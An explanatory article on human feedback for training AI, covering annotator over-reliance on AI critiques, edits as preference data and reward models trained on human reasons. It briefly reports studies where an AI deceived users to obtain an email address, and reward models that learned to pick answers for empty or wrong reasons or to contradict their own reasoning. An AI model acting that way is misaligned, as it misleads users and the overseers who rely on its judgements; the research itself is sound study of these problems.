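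The two opposing reports were meant to work like a debate. People who saw them did no worse on the assistant's errors, but they also did no better when one report was right. Their overall accuracy was the lowest of any group, at 64.9 percent. They had twice as much text to read as anyone else and may have ignored it.

The evidence that quotations help (p = 0.023) is weaker than it appears, because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group. Even if none of them worked, there would be roughly a one in five chance that at least one would do as well as quotations did. Quotations also didn't clearly beat most of the other kinds of help.

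Practice may explain much of the two-point gain that seemed to confirm the benefit of quotations in a later round. The researchers used the assistant's verdict for the sentences it was confident about and the majority verdict of people for the rest. Accuracy on the full set was 91.3 percent when those people had quotations and 89.3 percent when they were unaided. But the unaided figure came from the first round, and the later round was open to people who had since had practice. In a final round, unaided people had improved so much that quotations added almost nothing (90.5 percent with quotations, 90.3 percent without).

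By the final round, the full report with its confidence score was harmful even on average, lowering accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent. As annotators improve, following an assistant weaker than they are reduces their accuracy more.

### When the model is unsure

Jain also led a follow-up on a wider range of tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). Its 1,886 questions tested general knowledge, factual research, reading long texts and spotting an AI that was deceiving its user. When one set that was too easy for the model was left out, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the majority answer from unaided people was right 49.9 percent of the time.

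Other participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the 122 test questions on which it was least confident. This raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the model's 37.7 percent.

The gain came mainly from the questions the model got right. People's accuracy rose from 43.5 to 60.9 percent on those questions and from 19.3 to 24.6 percent on the ones the model got wrong, though the second increase could have been chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77 percent of the time when the model was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong.

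Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. It doesn't meet the stricter definition in the fact-checking study, because people did no worse on the model's errors than they would have done alone. When the model was wrong, people who adopted its suggestion were right 22.0 percent of the time, compared with 28.9 percent for those who rejected it. Adopting a suggestion could still lead to the right answer, presumably because the second of the two suggestions was sometimes correct. But people chose whether to follow the model, so those who did may have been less able or have faced harder questions. It is safer to conclude that the suggestions did little to help people notice the model's mistakes.

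The researchers also read through individual questions to see where the suggestions had helped. With a long story, people could use a suggested answer to find the part to reread, which made the answer quick to check. When checking was tedious, as with deeply nested logical expressions, some people seem to have accepted a wrong suggestion instead of working through the problem. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right, so a developer who shows annotators several critiques should vary the order of the critiques.

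On 15 questions, people answered incorrectly after seeing two wrong suggestions, although most people without suggestions had answered correctly. On 18 others, people answered correctly despite two wrong suggestions. Some of these results are probably due to chance, since only a few people answered each question.

### Which errors people catch

People catch some kinds of wrong suggestion much more often than others. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each table came with a suggested figure, supposedly from an AI, but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors in some.

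Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as two swapped digits, and about 77 percent of those where the figure belonged to a different year or category. They caught only 31 percent when spotting the error required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Annotators should likewise find it easy to dismiss a critique that complains of a missing heading when the heading is there. A critique with a subtle mistake about medicine is more likely to mislead them, and it is also the kind they are most likely to need help with.

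Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half the participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while the other half also had to supply the right figure. The second group rejected fewer suggestions, and so accepted more wrong ones. They also rejected fewer correct ones, which is why their overall accuracy did not fall (68 percent, against 66 percent for the first group).

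A preference project could easily create the same incentive by requiring annotators to write a reason only when they disagree with the AI's critique, because agreeing would then be quicker. Asking for a reason either way would remove that incentive, though annotators could still copy the critique.

### Why a shared suggestion raises agreement

Annotators who see the same suggestion will agree with each other more often, whether or not it is right. Suppose two annotators never read the answers, and each copies an AI's choice 70 percent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. They both copy in 49 percent of cases, where they always agree, and they agree in half of the other 51 percent, so total agreement is 74.5 percent. If the AI chooses A and B equally often, Cohen's kappa is 0.49, which looks like moderate agreement between annotators who used some judgement.

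Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much annotators follow AI suggestions on an interpretive task. They took 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the Covid-19 pandemic. Crowd workers chose from 20 labels for the themes in each quote, such as not wanting to get the virus or mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each quote without help. In three other versions of the task, five different people per quote saw labels suggested by GPT-4. One version listed the suggestions under the quote, another added that they came from an AI, and the third highlighted them on the form in advance.

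A majority of annotators chose the labels GPT-4 suggested 40 percent of the time when they couldn't see the suggestions and 81 to 87 percent of the time when they could, depending on the version. The share of suggested labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8 percent to 38 percent when the form highlighted those labels in advance. Annotators who saw suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers, but they spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quote instead of 54, partly because they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

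The suggestions also changed the labels enough that a researcher studying why people get vaccinated would draw quite different conclusions. Majorities of unaided annotators found only four quotes in which people said they based their vaccine decisions on data, while majorities of those who saw GPT-4's list found 19.

GPT-4's labels may have been better, since crowd workers can be careless, but the higher agreement doesn't show that, and there was no independent answer key to check them against. Schroeder and colleagues also calculated GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. The average was 0.47 when unaided majorities supplied the answer key and 0.79 when the key came from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. When they repeated this with Meta's Llama, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The scores rose because the answer key had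 moved closer to the labels of the model that made the suggestions, not because either model had improved.

A developer who shows annotators an AI's critiques and then uses their labels to test that AI would have the same problem. Shared critiques could also erase real differences of opinion, much as arguments between human annotators can. To detect this, a developer can have another group judge a random sample of the pairs without critiques. If the critiques have shifted the labels, the developer should find out whether they pointed out errors that people had missed or led annotators to adopt the critic's preferences.

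### Explanations people like

Developers often train critics on people's judgements of which critique is better. This works only if people prefer critiques that help them judge well. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* that people may not prefer such critiques.

Participants read short posts and decided whether a person or an AI had written each one. The human posts came from Reddit and predated ChatGPT's release, and GPT-5.4 wrote the AI versions. Each post came with a list of hints about what to look for, but no verdict. One AI-written post described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. A hint could describe this phrase as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI, or as informal emotional language, which suggests a person. Both descriptions are true, but only the first leads the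 reader towards the right answer.

The researchers collected 18,891 preferences between pairs of hints and trained a reward model on them. They then used it to train another model, Qwen 3.6, to write hints that people would like. For comparison, they trained a second version of Qwen to write hints that would lead people to the right answer. They trained this version with a program that predicted people's decisions, built from 21,263 real decisions.

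People preferred hints from the preference-trained version to those from untrained commercial models 62.2 percent of the time. But they identified the posts correctly only about 54 percent of the time with these hints, compared with 50.2 percent with no hints and 63.8 percent with hints from the version trained on decisions.

The preferences themselves explain much of the failure. The researchers looked at pairs of hints for AI-written posts where one hint pointed to an AI author and the other to a human. People preferred the hint that pointed to an AI only 50.8 percent of the time. They also chose the longer hint 58.7 percent of the time when it had over 50 extra words. The model trained on these preferences mostly described AI-written posts in terms that people associate with human writing.

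The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The participants were volunteers who could stop at any time, and the website did not offer all versions over the same period. Only 97 people saw the hints trained on preferences, compared with 325 who saw the hints trained on decisions. But these problems alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than nine points.

The more helpful hints seem to work by steering readers, since 81.4 percent of those for AI-written posts pointed towards an AI author, compared with less than 40 percent for every other method. If Qwen misjudged a post, its hints would presumably steer readers towards the wrong answer just as effectively. Shu and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for posts that Qwen got right and wrong, so we can't tell from their study how much over-reliance its hints cause.

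OpenAI partly avoided the first problem in its CriticGPT work, because contractors could check critiques against a description of the planted bug. Most preference pairs have no such description, so asking annotators which critique they find more helpful could reward critiques that are merely long or convincing.

### Reducing over-reliance

Leaving out the verdict is the remedy with the most direct evidence. For the list of actions that increase oxygen, the annotator could see a biology textbook quotation about respiration instead of a critique with the verdict that the second answer is worse. But the hints about Reddit posts contained no verdicts, and many still pointed readers toward the wrong conclusion. A critic can mislead by selecting which evidence to show, so the annotator also needs a way to look for evidence it left out.

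Another remedy is to have annotators judge before they read the critique. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that requiring an initial decision can reduce over-reliance. But people may dislike this kind of help. According to Shu and colleagues, participants in the same study gave the worst ratings to the design that helped them most.

Judging first may also make people too attached to their own view. In the follow-up on diverse tasks, some participants seem to have rejected correct suggestions because they had formed a strong opinion from their first reading. The experts in *EduPanel*, who also judged first, were similarly slow to change their ratings. Still, if both judgements are recorded, the developer can use items with a known answer to count how often the critique turned a right judgement into a wrong one, and how often it did the reverse.

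A developer can also avoid the problem by letting the model label the items it is confident about and having people judge the rest without its help. In the fact-checking study, people judged 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or about 15 percent. They were almost 11 percentage points more accurate than the model on those, which raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7 to 89.3 percent. The true gain may be a little smaller, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

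On the more diverse tasks, the same approach raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 68.9 to 69.3 percent, and the experiment was far too small to establish a gain of that size. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify them. When the task was to spot a deceptive AI, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet Xu and colleagues found that the deception tasks offered some of the best opportunities for people to correct the model. In one of them, for example, people noticed when an AI was trying to get someone's email address, while the model was better at noticing suspicious links.

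Paying people for accuracy didn't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues offered some participants double their hourly pay if they were right at least 80 percent of the time. Among those offered the bonus, people who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still did worse on cases the assistant got wrong than people who worked unaided. Beck and colleagues promised a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, but it made no clear difference. In their study, people who were sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct suggestions. This was a correlation, so making annotators more sceptical might not have the same effect.

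Dividing the work by model confidence would be harder for preference pairs. Ordinary reward models are about as confident on pairs that annotators disagree on as on other pairs, so a developer who sent people only the low-confidence pairs would miss many of the disputed ones.

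## What does an edit or a suggested improvement add to a choice between two answers?

A choice between two answers shows a developer which one the annotator preferred, but not where the other went wrong or how to fix it. A suggested improvement can show both. An edit also produces a new answer, which should be better than the original, though this is much less certain than most projects that collect edits assume.

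### From an answer to a new pair

In an example that Wang and colleagues published with the HelpSteer3 dataset, a user's whole prompt was "Tourism marriage". The model replied with eight numbered points about weddings abroad and a list of ten destinations. One annotator called the reply mostly helpful but generic in places, and said the point about "unique experiences" was unnecessary. An editor deleted that point, renumbered the rest and changed nothing else. This gives the developer a new pair, the original answer and the edited one, in which the edited answer should win.

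An ordinary comparison could not have isolated that fault. Two answers from different models usually differ in length, tone, facts and layout at once, and a reward model needs many pairs to learn which differences matter. Here the two answers differ by one point in a list. However, the preference may be very weak, since many readers wouldn't notice the missing point.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the details in a comment help a model revise an answer. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about code and mathematics. In one case, it removed the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so the command would have deleted every account. Gemini also wrote short, casual complaints like those a user might type. Two models then revised the faulty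 answers with and without a complaint, and a stronger model checked whether the error was gone.

| What the complaint contained | Extra errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Extra errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 3.4 points | 10.3 points |
| What the problem was | 6.3 points | 16.7 points |
| How to fix it | 9.3 points | 31.6 points |

Without being told that anything was wrong, Gemini fixed 86 percent of the errors and Qwen, a much smaller model, fixed 49 percent. (The paper's running text gives a lower figure for Qwen but a similar gain.) Suggesting a fix helped much more than only saying the answer was wrong, especially for Qwen, which was less able to find the errors by itself. Only saying the answer was wrong did not always help. When the planted error swapped a cause and its effect, Gemini fixed 79.6 percent after being told it was wrong and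 84.8 percent without being told. That comparison covers only about 100 answers, so the difference could be chance, but a vague complaint may also lead a model to change something that was right.

### How HelpSteer3 collected its edits

HelpSteer3 is the largest of the projects described here. Over 7,000 annotators from more than 80 countries commented on answers in 2 to 10 sentences, or 50 to 250 words. Each comment opened with a verdict on a five-step scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Annotators saw both answers to a prompt before they finalised their comments, which was meant to stop them being too harsh about small faults. They could look up facts but could not use language models. (Wang and colleagues collected the choices in HelpSteer3-Preference separately.)

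Three to five people commented on each answer, and the researchers kept the three comments whose verdicts agreed most, because in early comments the one that disagreed with the rest tended to be mistaken. They used the same kind of filter on preference labels, but it is riskier for comments. If four annotators call a program perfect and the fifth rates it only slightly helpful because it deletes the user's files, the filter discards the most valuable comment.

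A separate group of editors then revised the answers based on the comments. They skipped answers that most annotators had called perfect, because there was nothing to improve, and answers that most had called not helpful, because those needed rewriting from scratch. The edits therefore cover only middling answers. The final dataset has comments on 81,642 answers but edits of 14,461.

Editors also wrote a summary of their changes, but the researchers hadn't asked them to record which comments they had used. To work this out, the researchers had a Llama model compare each comment with the summary, and dropped comments that the summary didn't seem to address. This would have removed any comment that an editor used but forgot to mention.

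### When editors follow their own opinion

Early in the project, editors often ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. One editor of the "Tourism marriage" answer did delete the point about unique experiences, but also cut a point about local economies, added a sentence on what vendors charge, and ended with new advice about marrying legally at home and holding a symbolic ceremony abroad.

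When Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of these disagreements, they found that the commenters were right much more often than the editors. They attribute this to incentives, since an editor who admits that an answer has a serious fault has to repair it, while a commenter only has to point it out. The bad edits shortened answers by an average of 122 characters, while edits that followed the comments made answers 32 characters longer. This fits their explanation, because deleting is easier than writing.

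The researchers had the work redone and kept the bad edits as examples of what not to do. A model trained only on the good edits returned about 30 percent of answers unchanged, possibly because human editors keep most of the original words, so an unchanged copy is close to the target edit during training. For 3,274 answers, the researchers paired the good edit once with the bad edit and once, to discourage copying, with the untouched original. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to train the editing model further, after which the copying stopped.

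These pairs are a good record of which edit followed its instructions, but a weaker record of which one a user would prefer. For example, a couple planning a wedding in Bali might find the advice about marrying at home first, which came from the "bad" edit, more useful than anything else in the answer.

### People can edit, or tell a model what to change

Comparing two answers is of limited use when both are poor. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta dealt with this by letting annotators improve the answer they chose, either by rewriting it themselves or by telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers instead of two, with the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Meta trained its reward model on these rankings. Ranking the edited answer first assumes that the annotator's changes improved it.

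Having a model make the changes saves people most of the work. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach in a training method called imitation learning from language feedback. An annotator reads a model's summary of a Reddit post and describes its most important shortcoming. A model writes five revised summaries based on that comment and picks the one that best addresses it. The developers then train a model to imitate the chosen revisions.

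A model can often improve a summary without any comment, so Scheurer and colleagues also tested revisions made without one. People preferred the revised summary to the original 59.4 percent of the time when the model had no comment and 63.9 percent when it had one, a difference small enough that it could be chance. Letting the model pick the best of five revisions raised the figure to 69.1 percent.

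The comments had a clearer effect on what the model changed. Its revisions resolved the annotator's main complaint 30.8 percent of the time without the comment and 49.6 percent with it. Each annotator also wrote an ideal summary of the same post, and other crowd workers judged that these summaries resolved the main complaint 74 percent of the time.

Choices between summaries were at least as useful as comments. Picking the best of 64 summaries with a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons beat every model the researchers had trained on revisions or on human-written summaries. Combining the two approaches worked best, producing summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 50.8 percent of the time, compared with 31.3 percent for the model trained on revisions alone. Comments seem to have improved the candidate summaries from which the reward model then chose.

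The wording of comments may matter too. In a 2022 version of the experiment, the researchers wrote the comments themselves and often stated what the summary should include. A hundred of these comments were enough to improve on the starting model, while a hundred from crowd workers were not. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the difference in comments was a significant cause, which would fit Don-Yehiya and colleagues' finding that suggesting a fix helps more than pointing out a problem.

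HelpSteer3 included a similar comparison, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues trained one editing model with comments and one without. On a benchmark of hard prompts, the model with comments scored 86.4 and the model without scored 84.5, slightly below the 85.0 for unedited answers. On a benchmark of easy prompts, the model without comments scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. The researchers conclude that comments help with difficult tasks, but the margins of error on the hard prompts overlap, and GPT-4 models judged all the answers.

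They also asked people to compare ordinary answers with those from their full system, which writes several drafts, comments on each, edits them and selects the best. On 44 usable prompts, people rated the system's answer better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. If the system made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9 percent of the time. The test also can't separate the benefit of editing from that of choosing among several drafts.

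### Marking the words that are wrong

An annotator can highlight the words at fault instead of writing a general comment. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators read pairs of long answers based on news articles, restaurant reviews, Wikipedia pages and research papers. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy", and chose the better answer in each pair. Across 277 answers, they marked 1,303 passages they disliked and 145 they liked.

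The annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, but hardly ever marked the same passages for the same reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues do not treat the low overlap as disagreement, because annotators did not have to mark every fault and might well accept a complaint that only another annotator had made. This explanation is plausible but untested. A second round in which annotators judged each other's marks, as they judged each other's explanations in *VariErr*, would show how many of the marks other people accept.

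Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that had written the answers, then rewrote one disliked passage at a time. Each revision formed a training pair with the version before it. The researchers trained copies of the model on different kinds of pairs and had people compare the copies' answers to 40 new prompts. The scores below are Elo ratings, in which a larger gap means the higher-rated model is expected to win a larger share of comparisons.

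| What the model learned from | Elo rating from human judges |
| --- | --- |
| No further training | 1383 |
| Ordinary pairs of answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and a version with one fault rewritten | 1525 |
| Original answer and the fully rewritten version | 1612 |
| Every version and the next | 1634 |

The model trained on the full chain of revisions scored 169 points higher than the model trained on ordinary pairs, so it should win about 73 percent of the time. With only 263 human comparisons across all the models, the true gap could be anywhere from 4 to 247 points, which corresponds to win rates from just over 50 percent to about 80 percent. A GPT-4 judge made many more comparisons and also found a large gap. Marking the passages took slightly longer than making a plain choice, at 455 seconds per pair against 419 after a median-based cleaning of the timings.

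But the researchers didn't have Llama rewrite its answers without the annotators' marks, so some of the gain may come from the rewriting itself. In Scheurer and colleagues' experiment, a model's unaided revisions beat the originals. The Llama study also didn't establish that every step was an improvement, and its researchers concede that a half-revised answer may be worse than the one before it because its parts no longer fit together.

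One of their published examples shows how much can depend on taste. The original answer said that a restaurant reviewer expected generous toppings on nachos. The rewritten version also explained why well-covered chips matter and how a poor ratio of toppings can make a dish feel incomplete. An annotator who wanted more depth might welcome this, while another might call it padding.

### Comments from users themselves

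Unlike hired annotators, users know what they wanted, and they often object to an answer in their next message. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected 1,000 of these objections from real conversations and repeated their revision experiment. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the complaint 89 percent of the time with the user's comment and 70 percent without it. Qwen3-8B resolved it 53 percent of the time with the comment and 26 percent without it.

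These gains are less trustworthy than the ones for planted errors. A model judged whether each revision had resolved the complaint, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors). A model is also to be expected to satisfy a complaint more often after reading it, and a real user's complaint may be wrong, whereas a complaint about a planted error is known to be correct.

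When a stronger Gemini model compared the two revisions directly, it more often preferred the one written without the user's comment. With real comments, it preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revision written without the comment 55 percent of the time and the one written with it 33 percent, and the rest were ties. The result for Qwen was similar. On planted errors, it again favoured Gemini's revisions written without comments, by 38 to 27 percent, but it favoured Qwen's revisions written with them.

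Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the judge was wrong. They examined 205 planted errors that Gemini had fixed only with the help of a comment. The judge should have preferred the corrected revision every time, but it did so in only 54.6 percent of cases. Models made more style changes when they had no comments, and the judge seems to have favored those changes and missed the errors. A developer who relies on a model to decide whether user comments are worth collecting could therefore discard useful comments.

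The argument is weaker for real comments because nobody knows for certain which revisions were better. The researchers tried having people compare the revisions, but the answers were too long and the subjects too varied for them to do it reliably.

The study also left out about half of the users' comments because they would not apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan. Leaving out such comments makes sense for training a model that serves everybody. But if the aim is to match the original user's intent, they may be the most informative comments, since no annotator could have guessed that this user wanted a vegan recipe.

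### Would anyone else prefer the edited answer?

Translators have corrected machine output for years, and Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, propose using these corrections as preference pairs. They argue that such pairs are reliable "by construction" because an editor writes the new version to improve on the old one, whereas an annotator comparing two plausible translations may struggle to say which is better.

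That guarantees only that the editor meant to improve the text. In HelpSteer3, editors who ignored the comments presumably thought they were improving the answers too. Berger and colleagues report that the corrected translations score higher than the raw ones (95.6 against 92.8 for German and 95.3 against 93.1 for Russian), but software, not readers, produced these scores.

Some direct evidence from people exists for translation. *Post-editese* (2019) describes an earlier study in which 49 percent of respondents preferred a machine translation that a person had corrected, 42 percent preferred a fully human one, and 9 percent preferred the raw machine output. Respondents also took time and cost into account. Raw output is the fastest and cheapest option, so the low preference for it is good evidence that they found the corrections worthwhile.

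This may not carry over to chatbot answers. A translator can check each change against the source text, which determines what the translation should say. The editor of the "Tourism marriage" answer had only that two-word prompt, and one commenter had already pointed out that it gave no context. All three commenters and the editor might agree that the new answer is better even if the user wanted something else, such as statistics on wedding tourism.

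Edits that users make to their own drafts avoid this problem. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that someone who corrects an email before sending it has a stake in getting it right. But they may fix only the worst sentence. The edited email is then a poor example of what they would ideally have written, though probably still better than the draft. In such cases, Misra and colleagues suggest training the model to prefer the edit to the draft rather than to imitate the edit.

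Their mathematical analysis makes an assumption about how reliable these preferences are:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

Here *q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) is the chance that a user who asked for *x* and received *y* will change it to *y′*, and π\* is the chance that an ideal model would write each version. If an ideal model would write a polite email four times as often as a curt one, users who receive the curt email are four times as likely to make it polite as users who receive the polite one are to make it curt. So even in theory, some edits make the response worse. Misra and colleagues tested their methods on simulated users, so how often real users make such edits is unknown.

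An answer that nobody edited is also hard to interpret. In Berger and colleagues' training data, editors left 57 percent of the Russian translations unchanged but only 6 percent of the German ones. The Russian translations may have been better, or the editors may have had lower standards or less time.

Training usually treats every edited answer as certainly better than the original. A developer can test this by showing both answers to new annotators, in random order and without saying which is which. Where possible, the person who wrote the prompt should also choose. If new annotators chose the edited version only 60 percent of the time, the model would be learning one editor's taste from many of those pairs. None of the chatbot projects described here seems to have published such a test of its human edits.

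## Do reward models learn more from judgements that come with reasons?

Written reasons can help train a reward model even if they don't change any labels. In the oxygen example, the label records only that the annotator preferred the first list, but the annotator also gave the lettering as the reason.

The results depend on how developers use the reasons. Training a model to copy people's reasons has worked worse than training it on their choices alone. Rewarding a model for making the same points as people has worked better in several experiments, but one of the main methods lost most of its advantage when another team tried it.

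### Copying people's justifications

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to imitate the written justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference. The model read a prompt and two answers, wrote a justification in the annotators' style, and then stated which answer was better. A model that writes its assessment before choosing an answer is called a generative reward model. For comparison, they trained the same Llama model to state only its choice. They also trained ordinary, or scalar, reward models. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer.

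| What the model learned to do | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a justification, then choose | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 88.1 |
| Choose only | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| Score each answer (best scalar model) | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 94.1 |

The best scalar model also learned from the annotators' helpfulness ratings, so its score of 94.1 is not a fair comparison. Scalar models trained only on the choices scored 91.5, or 92.7 when the loss gave more weight to strong preferences. The models therefore benefited from a one-click rating of preference strength but not from written justifications of about 100 words.

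The fair test of the written explanations is 88.1 against 90.0, since both models started from the same Llama model and learned from the same pairs. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model learns why one answer is better more effectively by working it out for itself than by following people's explanations. They think the scalar models lead because scoring one answer at a time is easier than comparing two.

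The results by category complicate this explanation. The model that wrote justifications lost six points on reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, but gained two on hard chat, the category closest to its training data. The justifications may have helped it with conversation but not with other subjects. Training on up to three justifications per pair instead of one raised the hard chat score from 71.7 to 82.2.

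The training set had only 6,766 pairs, and the annotators wrote their reasons however they liked. Wang and colleagues warn that a larger dataset, or one with more structured reasons, could lead to a different conclusion.

### Right choices with the wrong reasons

Most developers of generative reward models now train them by trial and error rather than by copying. The model writes several assessments of the same pair, each ending in a choice. Each assessment gets a reward, usually 1 if the choice matches the annotator's and 0 if it doesn't. The developers then adjust the model to make assessments with above-average rewards more likely.

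Rewarding a correct final answer works well for mathematics, because bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number. But a preference pair has only two possible answers, so a worthless assessment gets the full reward about half the time.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models choose correctly for bad reasons. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each model's critique of a HelpSteer3 pair made the same points as the human critique. Among correct choices, the critique failed this check 26 percent of the time for Gemini itself, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a small specialised reward model.

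One of their examples compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model rightly chose the first, but wrote that both were factually correct and that the first was better structured. The human critic had rejected the second answer because it inaccurately blamed the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI.

These rates probably overstate the problem, because a critique counts as flawed if it differs from what one person wrote. Careful annotators often choose the same answer for different reasons, as the *VariErr* explanations showed. It would be better to compare the rates with how often a second person's critique passes the same check, but the paper doesn't seem to give that figure.

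### Rewarding the points a person made

The same paper proposes RM-NLHF, a training method that gives an additional reward for a good critique. The procedure for each assessment is as follows.

1. A language model (GPT-5 mini) extracts the core points from the human critique and from the reward model's critique, leaving out trivial complaints.
2. It calculates how well the two sets match, using an F1 score.
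3. If the reward model chose the right answer and the score is above 0.5, the assessment earns the bonus.

The full reward is:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda B & \text{if the choice is right} \end{cases}$$

Here *B* is 1 if the critiques match well enough and 0 otherwise, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the human critique has two core points and the model's has three. If two of them match, the F1 score is twice the matches divided by the total number of points, or 4/5, and the assessment earns 1 + λ. If only one matches, the score is 2/5 and the assessment earns 1, the same as a lucky guess.

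The human critique matters because AI models are poor at judging a critique without a human one to compare it with. On a very small sample of 49 critiques that the researchers had checked by hand, GPT-5 mini was right 49 percent of the time when it judged the critique directly and 86 percent when it compared the critique's core points with those of a human critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73 to 92 percent.

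Most preference datasets don't include human critiques. For pairs without them, RM-NLHF uses a second model to predict the bonus that comparison with a human critique would have given. The researchers keep updating this second model because the reward model's way of writing changes during training. When they instead gave bonuses only on pairs with human critiques and used plain labels for the rest, the reward model did worse than one trained on labels alone.

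The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice on the same 164,000 pairs, once with the bonus and once without. The bonus improved its score on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports that the average rose from 61.6 to 64.8 percent, but the seven scores it lists for the model trained with the bonus average 63.4, which makes the gain about 1.9 points rather than 3.2.

The difference was larger when the researchers put the reward models to use. In one test, a language model wrote eight solutions to each of a set of programming problems, and a reward model picked one. The solutions picked by RM-NLHF, the model trained with the bonus, were right 86 percent of the time, and those picked by the labels-only model 75 percent. Without any selection, the language model was right 77 percent of the time, so selecting with the labels-only model gave slightly worse results than not selecting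 at all. The researchers also used each reward model to train a chatbot. Four AI judges preferred answers from the chatbot trained with RM-NLHF 52 percent of the time and answers from the other chatbot 39 percent, even though the first chatbot's answers were shorter.

### What training on labels does to a model's reasons

A month later, a separate group at Alibaba published a similar method in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They split the human reasons in HelpSteer3 into separate points and scored the model on how many it found, with higher scores for listing them early. The model received this score only when it made the right choice, so a right choice with no matching reasons received zero. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 82.9 percent on two benchmarks, compared with 76.8 percent when trained on labels alone. For a larger model,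 the average was 84.6 percent, compared with 80.3 percent.

Labels-only training also made the model's reasons worse. The model recovered 25 percent of the human points before training and 21 percent afterwards, compared with 37 percent for the model trained on reasons. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. Labels-only training rewarded picking the winner and complimenting it as much as checking an answer carefully, so the model stopped checking answers carefully.

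In one of the paper's examples, two OpenAI models chose correctly between two advertisements that had to promote a game called Tips in at most 100 characters. The stronger model, o3, gave as its reasons that the other advertisement broke the limit and never named the game. The weaker model, o3-mini, cited the better advertisement's emojis and its heading, "Under 100 Characters". A developer who saw only the choices couldn't have told the models apart, but o3-mini would probably have wrongly preferred a 300-character advertisement with the same heading.

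Reasons can't replace labels, however. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model learned to list good ones and then make a choice that contradicted them. *R-Align* (2026) describes a related method that also requires both, rewarding the model only if its choice is right and a second model accepts its reasoning.

### Turning critiques into checklists

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 60,000 training pairs, of which 12,000 have human critiques from HelpSteer3 and the other 48,000 have only labels.

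A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turned the human critiques into checklists of points that a good critique of each pair should make. A smaller model then learned to write such checklists from the prompt and the two answers, without seeing a human critique. This allowed it to write checklists for the 48,000 pairs that had none. Another model learned to compare a critique with a checklist and mark each point as matched, missing or wrong. The marks give a score that the researchers call Keypoint-F1:

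$$\text{Keypoint-F1} = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Here *m* is the number of points matched, *u* the number missing and *e* the number wrong. Suppose a checklist has five points, and the reward model's critique matches three, leaves one out and gets one wrong. The score is 6/(6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. If the critique had matched three and left out the other two, the score would have been 6/8, or 0.75. Misstating a point therefore lowers the score more than omitting it, which should discourage guessing.

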